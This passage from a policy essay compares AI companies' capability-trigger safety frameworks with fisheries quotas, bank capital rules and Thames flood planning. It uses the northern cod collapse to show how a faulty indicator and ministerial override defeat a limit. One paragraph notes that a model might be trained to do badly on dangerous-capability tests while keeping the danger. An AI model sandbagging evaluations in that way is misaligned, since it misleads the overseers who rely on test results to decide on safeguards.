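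Canada's northern cod, off Newfoundland and Labrador, fared much worse. After Canada took control of waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977, it set a target catch of roughly a fifth of the fishable stock each year. Scientists estimated the stock partly from their own surveys and partly from how much the trawlers caught per hour. Hourly catches stayed high even as the stock declined, because the remaining cod gathered in dense groups and crews got better at finding them.

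An error of this kind makes the rule fail even when everyone follows it. If scientists estimate a stock at a million tonnes when it is really 500,000, a catch limit of one-fifth of the estimate allows two-fifths of the stock to be caught. Later assessments found that fishing in the 1980s had been at least twice as intense as the target.

By early 1989 the scientists had realised that their estimates were too high. The target now required cutting the limit from 266,000 tonnes to 125,000. But Canadian law left the decision to the fisheries minister, and the government feared job losses in a region with little other work. It set the limit at 235,000 tonnes, 88 percent above the level its target required. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery for what it said would be two years, and about 30,000 people lost their work. It lifted the moratorium only in 2024, with an initial limit of 18,000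 tonnes.

The cod fishery failed in both ways. For most of the 1980s the indicator was wrong, and when scientists corrected it, the government overrode the result. Colder water may also have harmed the stock, so nobody can be sure that a limit of 125,000 tonnes in 1989 would have saved it. The limit would have given the stock a better chance, but the minister rejected it to avoid a loss, and the loss three years later was much greater.

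### What separated success from failure

| Condition | Thames | US banks | Pollock | Northern cod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The indicator moves before the harm | Yes | Too late in many cases | Yes | Surveys did better than trawler catches |
| There is enough time to respond | Doubtful if officials are right about 2050 | Often not, once capital had fallen | Yes | Probably, if managers had known the true stock earlier |
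| The law requires the response | Not for the barrier decision | Yes | Yes | No, the minister had discretion |
| Someone independent measures | Largely, with help from university scientists | Partly, since banks value their own loans and examiners check them | Largely | Partly, since the estimates relied on trawler data |
| Revision follows a schedule | Every 5 and 10 years | No | New limit every year | New limit every year |
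| Result so far | Deadlines moved earlier, main decision still open | Heavy losses | Catch cut, stock recovered | Collapse |

Four cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. But the banking case shows that legal force can't make up for a late indicator, and the cod case shows that annual revision doesn't help if the person revising the limit can ignore the evidence. Pollock, the only case that met all five conditions, also benefited from good luck.

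AI commitments are strongest on the first condition, because a capability can show up in tests before anyone misuses it, whereas bank capital falls only after loans have gone bad. But test results can arrive late, as they did in the laboratory trial of novice biologists. Precautionary activation partly makes up for this. It resembles acting on the watch list and has the same weakness, because developers do it largely at their own discretion.

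AI developers may not have enough time to respond, since Anthropic no longer requires a sixfold buffer and OpenAI had no published Critical standard ready for Astra. London's planners deal with part of this problem by keeping their options open. Until they choose one, the Environment Agency wants the right to the land each would need, because land is in high demand and planning takes a long time. A developer could similarly reserve enough secure computing capacity for the next level of safeguards before it knows exactly what they will be.

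In legal force, AI commitments are closer to the cod limits than to the pollock limits, because even where the law enforces a company's framework, the company may amend it first. Canada's fisheries minister could set a cod limit above the scientists' advice, but everyone could compare his figure with theirs. An AI company that raises its own trigger also changes the standard by which others would judge it, which the minister could not do.

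AI commitments are furthest from meeting the condition of independent measurement, because developers still run most of the tests and interpret the results. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) describes how the university's scientists analysed the sea-level data for the estuary's ten-year review. Neither they nor the agency stood to lose sales if sea levels were higher than expected.

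Companies often revise their frameworks, but Anthropic and OpenAI change their triggers when they choose to, not on a schedule. A fixed date would stop a company from choosing the moment and tell outsiders when to prepare their objections, though the company could still weaken a trigger. The Environment Agency followed its own timetable when it added a summary of its fifteen-year monitoring review to its website in August 2026.

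### Where the comparison is weak

An AI developer creates the capability that its trigger measures. It decides what to train the model on and how hard to look for dangerous abilities, and it may be able to train a model to do badly on a test without removing the danger. The Environment Agency has no such control over the sea level. Pollock companies reduce the stock by fishing, but they don't decide how many young fish survive, and they can't inflate the survey's catch. Banks are the closest of these precedents, because a bank makes the loans, estimates their value and reports the capital that results, but the banking precedent is also one of the failures, which is not encouraging for AI commitments.

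Control over the indicator also has an advantage, because a developer can, in principle, always give itself enough lead time. If it discovers that its safeguards will be late, it can postpone its next training run, as Anthropic has done. London's planners can't delay sea-level rise if they discover that they need ten more years.

A developer can't control its rivals. The capital rules apply to every insured bank, and the pollock limit applies to the whole fleet, so no company loses customers to a competitor that ignores the rule. Pollock companies also knew that they would get their share back, while a developer that pauses has no such assurance. The pollock fishery is therefore a better model for a law or an agreement covering all the leading developers than for a promise by one of them.

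The fields also differ in how much people can learn from failure. Regulators could compare hundreds of failed banks with hundreds of survivors to see which signs preceded failure, and London has more than a century of tide records. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes to check whether their triggers come early enough. A rule can look sound for a long time if the emergency it was written for has not yet happened, as prompt corrective action did from 1992 to 2007.
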